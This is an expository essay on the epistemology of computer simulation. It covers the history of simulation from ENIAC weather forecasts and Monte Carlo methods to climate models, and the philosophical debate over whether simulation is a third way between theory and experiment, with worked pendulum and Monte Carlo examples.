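# The epistemology of simulation: whether simulations stand between theory and experiment

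## What a simulation is, and why it is called a third way of doing science

A computer simulation is a program that works out, step by step, how a system behaves, so that scientists can learn about the system from the program's output. Simulation entered science just after the Second World War, in meteorology and nuclear physics, and has since spread to astrophysics, engineering, climate science, epidemiology, economics and sociology. Scientists in many of these fields call it a third way of doing science, beside theory and experiment. Philosophers of science have argued over that description since about 1990, and their dispute is about where the knowledge gained from a simulation comes from. Suppose a program shows a storm turning north, and a forecaster concludes that the real storm will too. If the forecaster knows this, the knowledge could come from the physics in the program, the arithmetic,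 the records of earlier storms, or perhaps the running of the machine itself.

In this debate, a theory is a body of general principles that covers many systems, as Newton's mechanics does. A model is more specific. In *The World as a Process*, the philosopher Stephan Hartmann (1996) calls it "a set of assumptions about some system". Some of these assumptions may come from a theory, while others describe the particular case. The billiard-ball model of a gas combines Newton's mechanics with the assumption that the gas consists of point-like particles moving chaotically in a box. A physicist can derive the law relating pressure, volume and temperature from this combination. An experimenter changes something under controlled conditions and watches what follows, whereas an observer watches without interfering, as astronomers mostly have to. The target system is the part of the world the inquiry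 is meant to tell us about, which need not be the object being tested. Engineers who put a small model wing in a wind tunnel, for example, want to know about the aircraft.

In 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann and two meteorologists, Jule Charney and Ragnar Fjørtoft, computed weather forecasts for the United States on the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. The equations of air flow treat the atmosphere as continuous, but no machine can store a value for every point in it. *Numerical Experimentation*, by the physicist Marie Farge, recounts that the team used a grid of 15 by 18 points, about 736 kilometres apart, and replaced the equations with arithmetic that calculated how the values at those points changed over time. This replacement is called discretisation, and the equations in their computer-executable form are the simulation model. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours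 to compute. It also contained errors, which the team blamed partly on the coarse grid and partly on physical effects they had left out.

### Narrow and broad definitions

In the narrow sense, a simulation is a computer program that uses step-by-step methods to approximate the behaviour of a mathematical model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) adds that, strictly, this means one version of the program, in one language, on one machine, because changing any of these can change the results. In the broad sense, a simulation is the entire study, which consists of choosing a model, writing the program, turning the output into pictures, and giving reasons to believe that the results hold for the target system. Eric Winsberg calls this a "simulation study" and warns that its results, unlike those of a simple computation, are not automatically reliable.

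Much of the disagreement about simulation's place in science depends on whether a writer means the computer run alone or the whole study around it. The ENIAC run by itself looks like a long calculation, but the study also included comparing the computed weather with the recorded weather, which goes beyond calculation. But theorists also compare their pen-and-paper results with records, and nobody concludes from this that their work lies between theory and experiment.

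Most philosophers' attempts to define simulation exactly have started from Paul Humphreys's *Computer Simulations* (1991), a paper for the 1990 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association. Humphreys proposed that a computer simulation is any method that uses a computer for "exploring the properties of mathematical models" where analytic methods fail. An analytic solution is a formula, found by ordinary mathematics, that gives the answer for any starting values. Most of the equations that interest scientists have no known analytic solution.

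Hartmann raised two objections to Humphreys's definition. It does not mention time, though scientists reserve the word "simulation" for models of things that change over time. Scientists also simulate systems whose equations they can solve, sometimes because a moving picture may teach them more than a complicated formula. Hartmann instead proposed that a simulation "imitates one process by another process", where a process is an object or system whose state changes in time. R. I. G. Hughes replied in 1999 that this leaves out simulations that reproduce a system's structure but not its development.

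Humphreys revised the definition to address both criticisms in *Extending Ourselves* (2004). In the new version, a concrete computing device gives a "core simulation" of an object or process when it produces, through a process that takes time, solutions to a computational model that correctly represents that object or process. The representation can be dynamic (showing change over time) or static (showing a fixed state). If the model also correctly represents the structure of the real system behind the behaviour, the device gives a core simulation of that system with respect to that behaviour. A full simulation also needs a correct representation of the output, such as an accurate image. The revised definition separates the time the computer takes from the time that passes in the target system, so a computer can take an hour to simulate something that does not change. It also makes the physical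 computer part of the simulation, a point later used by philosophers who think of simulations as experiments.

The word "correctly" is a problem because, taken literally, it implies that a program that gets the storm wrong was never a simulation of the storm. Ramón Alvarado, who regards simulations as instruments, therefore required in 2023 only that the thing represented be "designed or hypothesized" to mimic another system, since a broken thermometer is still a thermometer. In *A Formal Framework for Computer Simulations* (2019), Juan Durán collects definitions going back to 1961 and doubts that any single one will cover the field. He sorts them into two families. One treats simulation as a technique for solving equations that people cannot solve by hand, and the other treats it as a way of describing how a target system behaves.

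### Kinds of simulation

Scientists usually use equation-based simulations when an established theory governs the target system. Some follow separate bodies, as when astronomers compute the gravitational pull among the many masses that form a galaxy. Others, like the 1950 forecast, treat the target as a continuous medium and update its temperature, pressure or velocity at the points of a grid.

In an agent-based model, each of many individuals follows its own local rules, and no equation governs the system as a whole. The modeller looks for a pattern in the result. In the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, agents of two colours on a chessboard prefer neighbours of their own colour. Even a mild preference produced a segregated board after repeated rounds. Such models are most common in the social and behavioural sciences, but ecologists and epidemiologists also use them.

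Monte Carlo simulations use random numbers. To estimate pi, a program can scatter points at random over a square with a circle fitted inside it and count the share that land in the circle, which is close to pi divided by four. Till Grüne-Yanoff and Paul Weirich deny that such a computation simulates anything, because the scattering does not represent a process under study. The objection is weaker when the process being studied is itself random, as when a neutron may or may not split the next atom it meets. Physicists developed the method for this neutron problem, and people first began to speak of something between theory and experiment in connection with that work.

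### How simulation came to be called a third way

Von Neumann had met the limits of ordinary mathematics in his wartime work on the atomic bomb. The equations of shock waves are nonlinear, meaning roughly that effects do not simply add up, and the historian Ulf Hashagen, in *The Computation of Nature*, describes von Neumann's attempts to solve them by traditional methods as a miserable failure. In 1946 von Neumann proposed using large computing machines instead. He noted that physicists were carrying out many difficult experiments merely to establish facts that theory ought in principle to yield. Engineers use wind tunnels, for example, because they cannot solve the equations of air flow, not because they doubt the underlying laws. A computer that replaced the tunnel would do the work of an experiment by calculating from theory, so from the start simulation could be classed as either experiment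 or theory.

The designers of the hydrogen bomb could rely on neither theory nor experiment, as Peter Galison explains in his 1996 historical study *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone*. The equations had to cover nuclear reactions, radiation and exploding fluid all at once, and nobody could solve them. Experimenters could not work at a hundred million degrees, and they had no controlled version of fusion to study, as Enrico Fermi's reactor had provided for the earlier fission bomb. So von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and their colleagues planned to follow a sample of particles through an imaginary bomb and use random numbers to determine what each particle did next. Von Neumann's 1949 plan divided the bomb into 20 concentric zones and the explosion into 100 time steps, with about a thousand sample particles. He estimated that one person with a desk calculator would have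 needed 211 years to do the calculation.

Physicists rejected Edward Teller's first design for the hydrogen bomb on the basis of calculations, without a test explosion. In 1950 Ulam and Cornelius Everett found that igniting it would take prohibitive amounts of tritium, a rare and very expensive form of hydrogen. Ulam and Fermi then found that the reaction would not spread through the fuel, and larger computer runs gave the same result. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller arrived at a different design, which the United States tested in 1952.

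Galison concludes that the Monte Carlo method moved physics to a place "at once nowhere and everywhere on the usual methodological map". The phrase became a starting point for the philosophical debate, though later research has corrected the history behind it. According to *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, the first Monte Carlo simulation on a computer ran in April 1948 and followed neutrons through a fission weapon. An earlier fusion problem, run on the same machine in the winter of 1945 to 1946, had not used the method. The correction makes the origins of simulation look less exotic, because fission bombs had already exploded and designers could test new ones. Simulation was attractive partly because, unlike a test, it used up no uranium or plutonium, which is close to von Neumann's original hope of saving on experiments.

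Philosophers took up the subject around 1990. At the meeting where Humphreys presented simulation as a way of dealing with unsolvable equations, the physicist Fritz Rohrlich (1991) went much further. In *Computer Simulation in the Physical Sciences*, Rohrlich argued that simulation is a qualitatively new methodology that lies "somewhere intermediate" between theoretical science and the empirical methods of experiment and observation, and that its arrival is a milestone somewhat comparable to those of Galileo and Newton. Humphreys also used the language of experiment, titling a 1994 essay "Numerical Experimentation". In 1996 Hartmann cited both of them for the idea of an intermediate method and treated working out what the idea amounts to as the philosopher's task. Hartmann also listed five uses of simulation, only one of which was to replace an experiment. The others included suggesting hypotheses,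 supporting real experiments and teaching.

The slogan comes largely from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in 1997 called simulation a third way of doing science, in contrast to both deduction and induction. Practitioners repeat it. Farge calls numerical experimentation "a third way to study nature", although she places it closer to experiment than to theory. According to Hashagen, most historical and philosophical work on scientific computing starts from the assumption that there is a third way, but Hashagen has doubts about how new it is. Astronomers had been using teams of human calculators to approximate the motions of three mutually attracting bodies since the eighteenth century.

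### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that simulation lies between theory and experiment can be about how scientists work, where their knowledge comes from, or how far to trust the results. Writers switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph. The three claims need different evidence, and one can accept any of them and reject the rest, so each has to be examined separately.

The claim about practice is that simulators work partly like theorists and partly like experimenters. Keith Roberts, a physicist whom Galison quotes at length, compared a program to an algebraic formula, because it covers any number of cases and belongs to no particular place or scale. He compared each run to a single experiment, because it gives only one set of numbers. Roberts advised colleagues to think of the program as the apparatus, and to keep notebooks, run controls and estimate errors. Herman Kahn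 of the Rand Corporation insisted that anyone who reports a probability from a Monte Carlo run must also report its uncertainty, as experimental physicists do with their measurements. Rohrlich's phrase for the new method, "experimentation with theoretical models", fits this reading well. Historians can check the claim by looking at what simulators did. But bookkeepers also keep records and look for errors, so similar working habits do not by themselves show that simulators find things out the way experimenters do.

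A bolder claim is that simulation produces knowledge that comes from neither of the usual sources, which are observing the world, with or without an experiment, and inferring something from what we already accept. Gilbert King, an industrial chemist, came near to saying so around 1950. When dye spreads along a thin tube, its molecules move left and right at random. A computer can imitate them with the equivalent of coin tosses, without anyone writing down the differential equation for diffusion, and King held that this gets closer to nature than the equation does. The argument lost much of its appeal once scientists used random numbers on problems that had no element of chance. *Science in the Age of Computer Simulation*, a Physics Today review of Winsberg's book of that name, argues instead that simulation yields knowledge that deduction from theory cannot, because modellers combine several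 theories and add unphysical devices such as artificial viscosity, a made-up stickiness in a simulated fluid. That would separate simulation from deduction out of a single theory, but it may not separate it from inference altogether. Durán thinks that anyone who regards a simulation as a mathematical model solved on a machine has no need to place it between theory and experiment.

The remaining claim is that simulation results deserve more trust than theory and less than experiment. The metaphor of a middle position suggests this ranking, but early practitioners did not agree on it. In 1966, Daniel Teichroew and John Lubin called simulation "a technique of last resort", for use when analytic methods had failed, which puts it below theory. Kahn thought Monte Carlo runs more useful than experiments for testing an analytic calculation, because the run and the calculation are certain to share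 the same physical assumptions. Such a run can help show whether the calculation is right, but not whether the shared assumptions are. The ranking also matters outside philosophy. The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality* describes American weapons designers who joined the laboratories after the test ban of 1992 and have seen nuclear explosions only on computer screens and in virtual-reality chambers. They cannot set off a real explosion to check a simulated one.

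## From equations to a running program: what theory supplies and what it does not

One way to find out where a simulation's knowledge comes from is to build a very simple one and keep track of what goes in. A pendulum will do. Suppose a student pulls a small, heavy bob on a one-metre string 60 degrees to one side and lets go. Newton's mechanics gives an equation for the motion:

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

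Here θ is the angle between the string and the vertical, L is the length of the string, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. The left-hand side is the bob's angular acceleration, and the minus sign means gravity pulls the bob back towards the middle. Theory supplies the form of the equation, but the numbers come from measurement, including g, which physicists found by timing falling and swinging objects.

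Textbooks usually replace sin θ with θ, because the two are almost equal when the angle is small. The simplified equation has an easy solution, in which one full swing, there and back, takes 2π√(L/g), or 2.006 seconds. At 60 degrees, however, θ is 1.047 radians and sin θ is only 0.866, so the simplified equation makes gravity's pull too strong and the swing too quick. The full equation gives 2.153 seconds, about 7 per cent longer.

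A program computes the second figure by moving the bob forward in short steps, for example a hundredth of a second each. It stores the bob's angle and angular speed. The simplest rule is to calculate the acceleration from the current angle, use it to update the speed, and use the old speed to update the angle. At 60 degrees the acceleration is −8.50 radians per second squared, so after the first step the speed is −0.085 radians per second. The angle has not changed, because the old speed was zero. In the second step it falls by 0.00085 radians, about a twentieth of a degree. After about 215 steps the bob has swung across and come back.

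Released at 60 degrees, the simulated bob comes back to about 66. No real pendulum rises above its point of release, and the equation does not allow it either, because it implies that the pendulum's energy stays constant. The extra height comes from the arithmetic. The rule treats the changing speed as fixed during each step, and the resulting errors add a little energy on each swing. With steps a tenth as long, the bob returns to about 60.6 degrees. Updating the angle with the new speed instead of the old one also fixes the problem, without extra computation. The swing then stays within a small fraction of a degree of 60 however long the program runs, and the period is right to about a thousandth of a second. Both rules approximate the same equation more closely as the steps get shorter. Newton's mechanics contains neither rule, but it gives the student a reason to prefer the one that keeps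 the energy steady.

The equation also has no terms for air resistance, friction in the bearing or the stretching of the string. A real pendulum slows down and stops, while the computed one swings for ever. The student can add a term for air drag, but mechanics alone does not determine how strong the drag on this particular bob is. So the student calibrates the program, measuring how fast the real swings die away and adjusting the drag until the computed swings match. Calibration can hide other errors in the program. Suppose the real pendulum loses 1 per cent of its energy on each swing, and the student uses the first, faulty rule with steps of a thousandth of a second. The arithmetic adds a little under 2 per cent per swing, so the drag must remove nearly 3 per cent to match the measurements. The output fits the data, but the drag is almost three times too strong. If someone reruns the program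 with much shorter steps, the swings will die away more than twice as fast as the real ones.

### Storms, stars and useful falsehoods

Winsberg describes the path from theory to result as a chain of models, which Durán sets out in *Eric Winsberg y la epistemología de las simulaciones computacionales*. It begins with a bare description of a type of system, such as a weight on a string, to which the theory assigns a family of equations. Adding particular values and starting conditions gives a model of a specific case. The modeller then turns this into something a computer can execute, with whatever additions and omissions are needed to keep the computation manageable. The chain ends with a model of the phenomenon, which combines the output with everything else the researchers know and may consist of formulas, pictures and text. Each step is short enough for a student to check when the system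 is a pendulum, but involves judgement when it is a storm or a star.

Discretisation is already harder, because the program has to divide up space as well as time. The grid cannot represent anything smaller than the gap between its points. In the 1970s James Hansen's group at NASA built a climate model with cells up to a thousand kilometres on a side, so barely a dozen covered the contiguous United States. A thundercloud is too small to appear on such a grid, but clouds carry too much heat and water to leave out. Modellers therefore use a parametrisation, a formula that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a cell from the cell's average conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the parameters in such formulas need not be physical quantities, and that modellers may choose them for reasons that come from neither mathematics nor theory. Some climate scientists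 now train neural networks to estimate the clouds' effects. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh, who examined several cases in 2021, doubts that these networks are as reliable as formulas based on physical causes.

Parametrisations need calibration, as the drag on the bob did, and often there is less to calibrate them with. Durán reports that, for Winsberg, a simulation can be calibrated by comparing it with experiment, by analysing its results, or by comparing it with other simulations. The last is risky because a model adjusted to agree with another may take over its mistakes.

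Modellers also leave out some effects and add something else to make up for them. Winsberg's example is a simulation of a red giant, a huge and unstable star. The star's gas has viscosity, which strongly affects how the star behaves but acts at scales too small for any reasonable program to simulate. So the researchers use equations for a fluid with no viscosity and add an improvised factor to compensate.

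Some additions are plainly false. Von Neumann used an unphysical "artificial viscosity" to handle shock waves. A shock front is much thinner than a grid cell, and ordinary step-by-step arithmetic produces wild oscillations on either side of it. The artificial viscosity spreads the front over a few cells and damps the oscillations. The method needs less of it on a finer grid.

Winsberg discusses simulations of a crack spreading through silicon. At the tip of the crack, where bonds are breaking, the program uses quantum mechanics. Further out it treats the atoms as classical particles, and further still it treats the solid as continuous. Along the edge of the quantum region, some silicon atoms have bonds with nothing at the other end, which would spoil the calculation. The modellers fill these gaps with invented "silogen" atoms, which have some of the properties of silicon and some of hydrogen.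 Winsberg calls silogen a fiction because nobody offers it as even a rough description of what is there. The modellers include it to make the simulation of the whole crack accurate.

### The atmosphere that blew up

The example philosophers cite most often on this point is the meteorologist Norman Phillips's 1955 simulation, in Princeton, of the winds and pressures of the entire atmosphere. Most experts had thought the atmosphere far too complex for this, according to Küppers and Lenhard's *Validation of Simulation* (2005). Stone's *Numerical Models*, a set of MIT course notes, explains that Phillips simplified the equations to suit the computers of the time, for instance by ignoring the curvature of the Earth except for its effect on the Coriolis force. Küppers and Lenhard are therefore mistaken when they say that he used the "primitive equations", the set on which later climate models rest.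 Some other parts of the model did not come from theory. Phillips's own paper, *The general circulation of the atmosphere* (1956), lists the strength of the heating, the vertical stability of the air and the type of friction as empirical elements. Even so, the simulation produced a jet stream and, in the middle latitudes, westerly surface winds, much as on the real Earth.

After about twenty simulated days the flow began to look strange, and by thirty days it no longer resembled anything ever seen on Earth. The energy of the winds had shot up for no physical reason. Phillips first suspected rounding, since a computer keeps only so many digits of each number, but the usual remedies did not help. The cause was the grid, which cannot represent waves shorter than about two of its intervals. When the calculation generates such waves, their values at the grid points match those of longer waves.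 The American Institute of Physics' *Arakawa's Computation Device* compares this to the false blotches seen when looking through one window screen at another. Each step of the calculation made some of these false waves larger, until they swamped everything else.

Most researchers tried to smooth the errors away before they could grow. Akio Arakawa, a meteorologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, went back to the equation. For a thin layer of air without friction it is

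∂ζ/∂t = J(ζ, ψ)

where ζ is the spin of the air at each point, ψ describes the flow, and J (the Jacobian) gives the rate at which the flow carries spin from place to place. It follows from this equation that two totals never change, the kinetic energy of the air and the sum of its squared spin. Arakawa (1966), in *Computational Design for Long-Term Numerical Integration of the Equations of Fluid Motion*, considered several ways of turning J into arithmetic on neighbouring grid points, all with the same order of accuracy. The usual version keeps neither total constant. A second version keeps the energy constant, and a third the squared spin. Arakawa found that the plain average of these three keeps both. That is enough to prevent an explosion, because if the sum of the squares over the whole grid stays the same, no single value can grow without limit.

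Küppers and Lenhard conclude from this that Arakawa no longer aimed to solve the equations, "not even in the limit" of an ever finer grid, and instead imitated the behaviour of the atmosphere. They add that Arakawa's assumption of constant kinetic energy contradicts both experience and theory, since friction turns some of the energy of real winds into heat. Lenhard developed the case further in *Computer Simulation* (2007), which describes simulation modelling as an exploratory cooperation between experimenting and modelling, in which data and phenomena can directly influence the model.

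The 1966 paper does not support the claim about the limit. Arakawa shows that the error of the new scheme shrinks with the square of the grid spacing, as in the usual scheme, so halving the spacing cuts the error to about a quarter. Arakawa also did not need to assume that energy stays constant, because the frictionless equation already implied it; the usual arithmetic had failed to preserve it. Friction belongs in separate terms, and Arakawa insisted that any terms added for processes smaller than the grid should rest on "physical considerations only", never on the need to remove false energy. By that standard, the smoothing methods, not Arakawa's scheme, introduced bad physics. Arakawa changed the equations the computer solves but not the equations of the fluid, much as the student did by switching to the second rule for the pendulum.

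Küppers and Lenhard's reading still has some merit. Colleagues asked why anyone should conserve a quantity that nature does not conserve, and according to the American Institute of Physics, Arakawa answered that holding the squared spin constant was only a device to make the calculation behave more realistically. Jule Charney, one of the 1950 forecasters, later ran three models of the atmosphere from the same starting conditions. Only Arakawa's produced the irregular, never-repeating patterns of real weather outside the tropics; the other two relied on heavy smoothing. This comparison gave modellers a further reason to prefer Arakawa's scheme, besides a theorist's proof of why it would not explode.

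### Does simulation need a new theory of knowledge?

Philosophers of science have mostly asked how evidence supports a theory. Winsberg argued from 1999 onwards that simulation raises a different question, how to justify the result, because the theory behind a simulation of a star or a storm is usually not in doubt. He held that the inferences leading to the result have three unusual features. They are downward, in that they start from accepted theory and work towards a particular case, requiring decisions that the theory does not settle. They are motley, because they also depend on parametrisations, programming tricks, fictions, hardware and the experience of the modellers. They are autonomous, in that researchers cannot justify the results just by comparing them with observations, since they often simulate things they cannot observe well, such as the interior of a star. Winsberg concluded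 that simulation has its own epistemology.

Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, replied in 2009 that ordinary models have the same features. Philosophers had known since the 1980s that scientists cannot simply derive a model from a theory, and fudge factors are not unique to computing. The liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus has them, and physicists can work it out with pencil and paper. The three features also do not make a result believable. Real-business-cycle models in economics start from theory, do not come straight from data and combine many kinds of approximation, yet many economists distrust them. This second point does not count against Winsberg, who meant the features as facts that a theory of simulation would have to explain, not as reasons to trust a result.

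Frigg and Reiss think two familiar questions remain once claims of novelty are set aside. The first is whether the model represents the target system correctly, which scientists have to ask about any model. The second is whether the computer's answers are close enough to the true solution of the model's equations, which is a mathematical question. Practitioners call work on the first question validation and work on the second verification. Frigg and Reiss illustrate the division with a pendulum whose arm has a hinge. The equation of motion has an analytic solution when the hinge is locked but none when it is free, so a computer has to calculate the free pendulum's motion step by step. But α still stands for the angle at the hinge and x for the position of the bob, and finding a formula for the free pendulum's motion would not change what the equation represents.

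This is convincing about what the symbols mean, but less so about what justifies the result. Frigg and Reiss themselves make a large concession here, granting that the Duhem problem is new within modelling. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction counts against a whole set of assumptions without showing which one is wrong. When a model with an analytic solution fails to fit the data, and the algebra is correct, the model's assumptions must be at fault. When a computational model fails, the fault may lie in the assumptions or in the method of calculation, and the data alone will not show which. Success is ambiguous too, because errors in the two may cancel out, as the excessive drag and the faulty rule did for the pendulum.

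According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Winsberg argues that modellers rarely choose equations purely for how well they describe the target system. They compromise between good description and what a computer can handle, and sometimes choose equations whose flaws will offset the errors of discretisation. If so, modellers adjust the equations and the method of calculation together until the combination works, and there is no independent set of "right equations" for validation to approve and verification to use as its standard.

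Frigg and Reiss anticipated this. They accept that in practice researchers do not validate and verify in two separate operations, but say that the two questions are still different and worth separating. The pendulum example supports their view. The student who suspects the drag can rerun the program with shorter steps, see the fit disappear, and learn that the arithmetic had produced it. Arakawa's case also supports their view, although Winsberg's side tends to cite it as evidence for its own. Researchers traced the explosion to the grid, and Arakawa fixed it by reasoning about the mathematics, without deciding whether the model represented the atmosphere well.

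The red giant simulation is harder for them. Its improvised factor represents whatever is too small for the grid to resolve, so how strong the factor should be depends on the grid. Astronomers who refine the grid need a different factor, and therefore different equations. They could keep the factor fixed while refining the grid, which is a fair test of numerical accuracy, but the results would approach the exact solution of equations that nobody believes. For simulations of this kind, Winsberg is right that it isn't useful to ask separately whether the equations are right and whether they are solved accurately, and that any trust in the result must rest on the equations and the method together. Artificial viscosity is a milder case. It is fictitious on every grid, but it shrinks as the grid gets finer, so the computed flow can still approach a solution of the original equations. How widely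 Winsberg's claim applies therefore depends on how many simulations are like the red giant one, which can differ from field to field.

Winsberg also replied that what is new is the combination of all three features. Frigg and Reiss find each feature in ordinary modelling, but their only example with all three is the business-cycle model. By their description, economists choose that model's approximations partly to make it easy to compute, so it is not a clear case of pencil-and-paper modelling. Still, a new combination of old difficulties does not obviously call for a new theory of knowledge. Frigg and Reiss agree that philosophers have no good account of how such a heavily altered model keeps the support of its theory. They see this as a gap in the study of complex models in general, which simulation has made more visible, and this seems fair on the examples given so far.

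Humphreys, also in 2009, defended the novelty of simulation on different grounds. He argued that scientists now depend on computations that exceed human abilities, including the ability to follow every step, whereas until recently they used methods that a person could in principle carry out and check. Humphreys thinks philosophers have missed this change because they ask what scientists can derive in principle, when science depends on what they can do in practice with the machines and time they have.

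Frigg and Reiss had criticised an earlier version of this emphasis on time. They say we would lose nothing if a computer could work out all of a planet's future positions in an instant, because each position would still carry the same date. They are right about the meaning of the output. But the ENIAC forecast of 1950 was ready no sooner than the weather it predicted, so nobody could have used it to know the weather in advance, however accurate it was. Humphreys is therefore right that practical limits belong in an account of what people can know through simulation. These limits do not make computation a further source of knowledge alongside theory and observation, because a faster machine would have given the forecasters the same numbers sooner.

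## Running a simulation as drawing a conclusion

If computation is not itself a source of knowledge, a simulation can only bring out what follows from what people put into it. Claus Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, defends a strong version of this idea, the argument view, on which a simulation is an argument, that is, a set of premises together with a conclusion they support. Beisbart took the idea from John D. Norton, a philosopher of physics who had claimed the same about thought experiments such as Galileo's falling bodies. Beisbart holds that for every run of a simulation, someone could write out an argument that justifies the result exactly as well as the run does, and that running the program amounts to going through that argument. Both claims concern a single run, not the whole study around it.

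Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, argue that a simulation can only be an inference. They accept only the two usual sources of knowledge, observation of the world (which they call discovery) and inference. The steps of an inference must preserve truth or at least make the conclusion very probable. Most experiments also involve some inference. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with oil drops in an electric field, he had to generalise from a few electrons to all of them, but he learned something new because he watched the drops. A program that computes a storm has no contact with the storm while it runs, so whatever a forecaster learns from it must come by inference.

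The argument assumes that there is no third source of knowledge. The philosopher James Robert Brown has proposed that thought experiments can provide one, a kind of direct insight into the laws of nature. Beisbart and Norton see no room for such insight in a simulation, because every step is a simple operation that a patient person could follow. Anyone who believes a simulation draws on a third source would have to say at which step the extra knowledge comes in.

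### One step as premises and conclusion

Beisbart's example is a piece of gum that swings on a thread from the ceiling while someone pushes it at regular intervals. The student's pendulum is simpler. Under the simplest rule, its second step looks like this as an argument:

- At 0.01 seconds, the bob's angle is 1.04720 radians.
- At 0.01 seconds, its angular speed is −0.085 radians per second.
- Over the next hundredth of a second, the angle changes by 0.01 times the speed at the start.
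- Over the same hundredth of a second, the speed changes by 0.01 times −9.81 sin θ, where θ is the angle at the start.
- Therefore, at 0.02 seconds, the angle is 1.04635 radians and the speed is −0.170 radians per second.

The conclusion follows with certainty and supplies the starting values for the next step. Beisbart insists that the statements are about a bob on a string, not just about numbers, because a scientist who runs a simulation is always simulating something. Marco Buzzoni objects in *Thought experiments, computer simulations, and real world experiments in scientific knowledge* (2025) that the argument view blurs the difference between empirical knowledge and the formal knowledge of logic and mathematics. Beisbart could reply that the conclusion is as empirical as the premises, since someone had to measure the angle and the strength of gravity.

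Writing the run out this way also helps to locate its errors. The computed bob swings too high although every step is valid, so at least one premise must be false. The false ones are the two rules, which hold the speed and the acceleration fixed during each step. The student could replace the rules with Newton's equation as a premise. The premises would then be much closer to the truth, but the computed angle would follow from them only approximately, and only if the student could show that the steps were short enough. Beisbart accepts that one can reconstruct the same run in several ways, depending on the purpose. He prefers to keep the rules as premises and to treat the move from them to the original equation as a further inference by the scientist.

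### Random draws that bring no news

Monte Carlo simulations seem to be a counterexample to the claim that running a simulation is drawing a conclusion. We learn how a coin lands by tossing it and looking, so running a program that depends on thousands of random draws seems to involve observing thousands of outcomes rather than inferring them. Humphreys argued in 1994 that such programs do not perform abstract inference, and placed them between experiment and numerical mathematics.

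Beisbart and Norton test their view on a calculation of π/4, which is about 0.7854. The curve y = √(1−x²), for x between 0 and 1, is a quarter of a circle of radius 1, and the area under it is π/4. The base has length 1, so the area equals the average height of the curve. A program can therefore pick N random values of x, compute the height at each, and take the average. Beisbart and Norton did this twice for each of three values of N, with these results:

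| Random points | One run | Another run | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8163 | 0.7733 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.7959 | 0.7749 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.7851 | 0.7875 | 0.002 |

The typical error in the last column follows from elementary probability. The square of the height is 1−x², and its average over the interval is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. The variance of the height is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

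2/3 − (π/4)² ≈ 0.6667 − 0.6169 = 0.0498

The square root of this, the standard deviation, is 0.223. Averaging N independent values divides the standard deviation by √N, so the typical error is 0.223/√N. All six results lie within one and a half times that figure. Each further correct digit requires about a hundred times as many points. This derivation uses the true value of π, but someone who did not know it could still bound the typical error, because the heights all lie between 0 and 1 and their standard deviation therefore cannot be more than 0.5.

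Beisbart and Norton reconstruct the argument on two levels. At the lower level, a long series of sums shows that the average height at the chosen points is 0.785052. The higher level is the inference from this average to the value of π/4. The points are spread evenly over the interval, and a theorem shows that the average over many such points is very probably close to the true value, so π/4 is very probably close to 0.785.

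The random numbers in these runs came from a formula, not from coins. To get each number, the program multiplied the previous one by 1,664,525, added 1,013,904,223, and kept the remainder after dividing by 2³². Starting from 0, the first number is 1,013,904,223. Dividing that by 2³² gives the point 0.236, where the curve has a height of 0.972. Anyone who starts from 0 will get the same points and the same answer, so the whole run is arithmetic.

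A roulette wheel or a Geiger counter would supply unpredictable numbers, but the final average depends on the numbers being spread evenly and hardly at all on which ones come up. The scientist has to know already that the device spreads them evenly in order to use it. The wheel and the counter would give nearly the same answer although they have almost nothing in common physically, so nobody can learn much about either device from the answer. Randomness is not even useful for this problem, since a hundred evenly spaced points give 0.7855, which is closer than most runs with 10,000 random points would get. Random points are more useful in problems with many variables, where a regular grid would need far too many points.

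Beisbart and Norton treat the simulation of a pollen grain jittering in a liquid in the same way as the calculation of π, although calculating π does not simulate a physical process. The program starts the grain at a point and adds a thousand random steps. It repeats this for many imaginary grains and averages their final positions. An experimenter with many real grains might use the same statistics, but each computed path follows from the step probabilities that the modeller assumed. If real grains moved differently, no number of computed paths would reveal it. The same is true of Gilbert King's imitation of dye molecules with coin tosses, since the dye's behaviour does not affect the coins.

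Beisbart and Norton allow one exception. Suppose scientists know that a physical device produces the right sort of random numbers for their problem, but do not know the probabilities behind them. Beisbart and Norton would not object to calling this procedure a real experiment, because its result would depend on an unknown fact about the device, which is not the case in ordinary Monte Carlo work.

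### How people learn from what they already know

People can learn from a conclusion that the premises already implied, because they do not know everything that follows from what they know. Most adults know how to add, for example, but still have to work out that 4,668,570,242 plus 6,980,836,254 is 11,649,406,496. Beisbart argues that a conclusion can be new simply because nobody believed it before.

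Eckhart Arnold (2011), in *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*, distinguishes new knowledge from new empirical data. Arnold's example is a 2010 study by the chemists Theodorus Goumans and Johannes Kästner of hydrogen atoms in outer space. The atoms can tunnel, meaning they get through an energy barrier without enough energy to climb over it. At the temperatures of outer space, this happens too slowly to measure in a laboratory. Goumans and Kästner simulated it and concluded that tunnelling helps hydrogen molecules to form there. This was new knowledge, because there was much less reason to believe it without the simulation. But the simulation derived the result from quantum mechanics and some modelling assumptions, without collecting any data from space.

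Winsberg had rejected this picture, calling it a mistake to see simulations as "tools for unlocking hidden empirical content" in a theory. Arnold replies that the content comes entirely from the theory and the modelling assumptions together, so he places simulation on the theoretical side of science. He finds the phrase "third way" misleading if it means that simulation stands between theory and empirical research. He also worries that people who think of simulations as experiments will underestimate the need to check them against real data.

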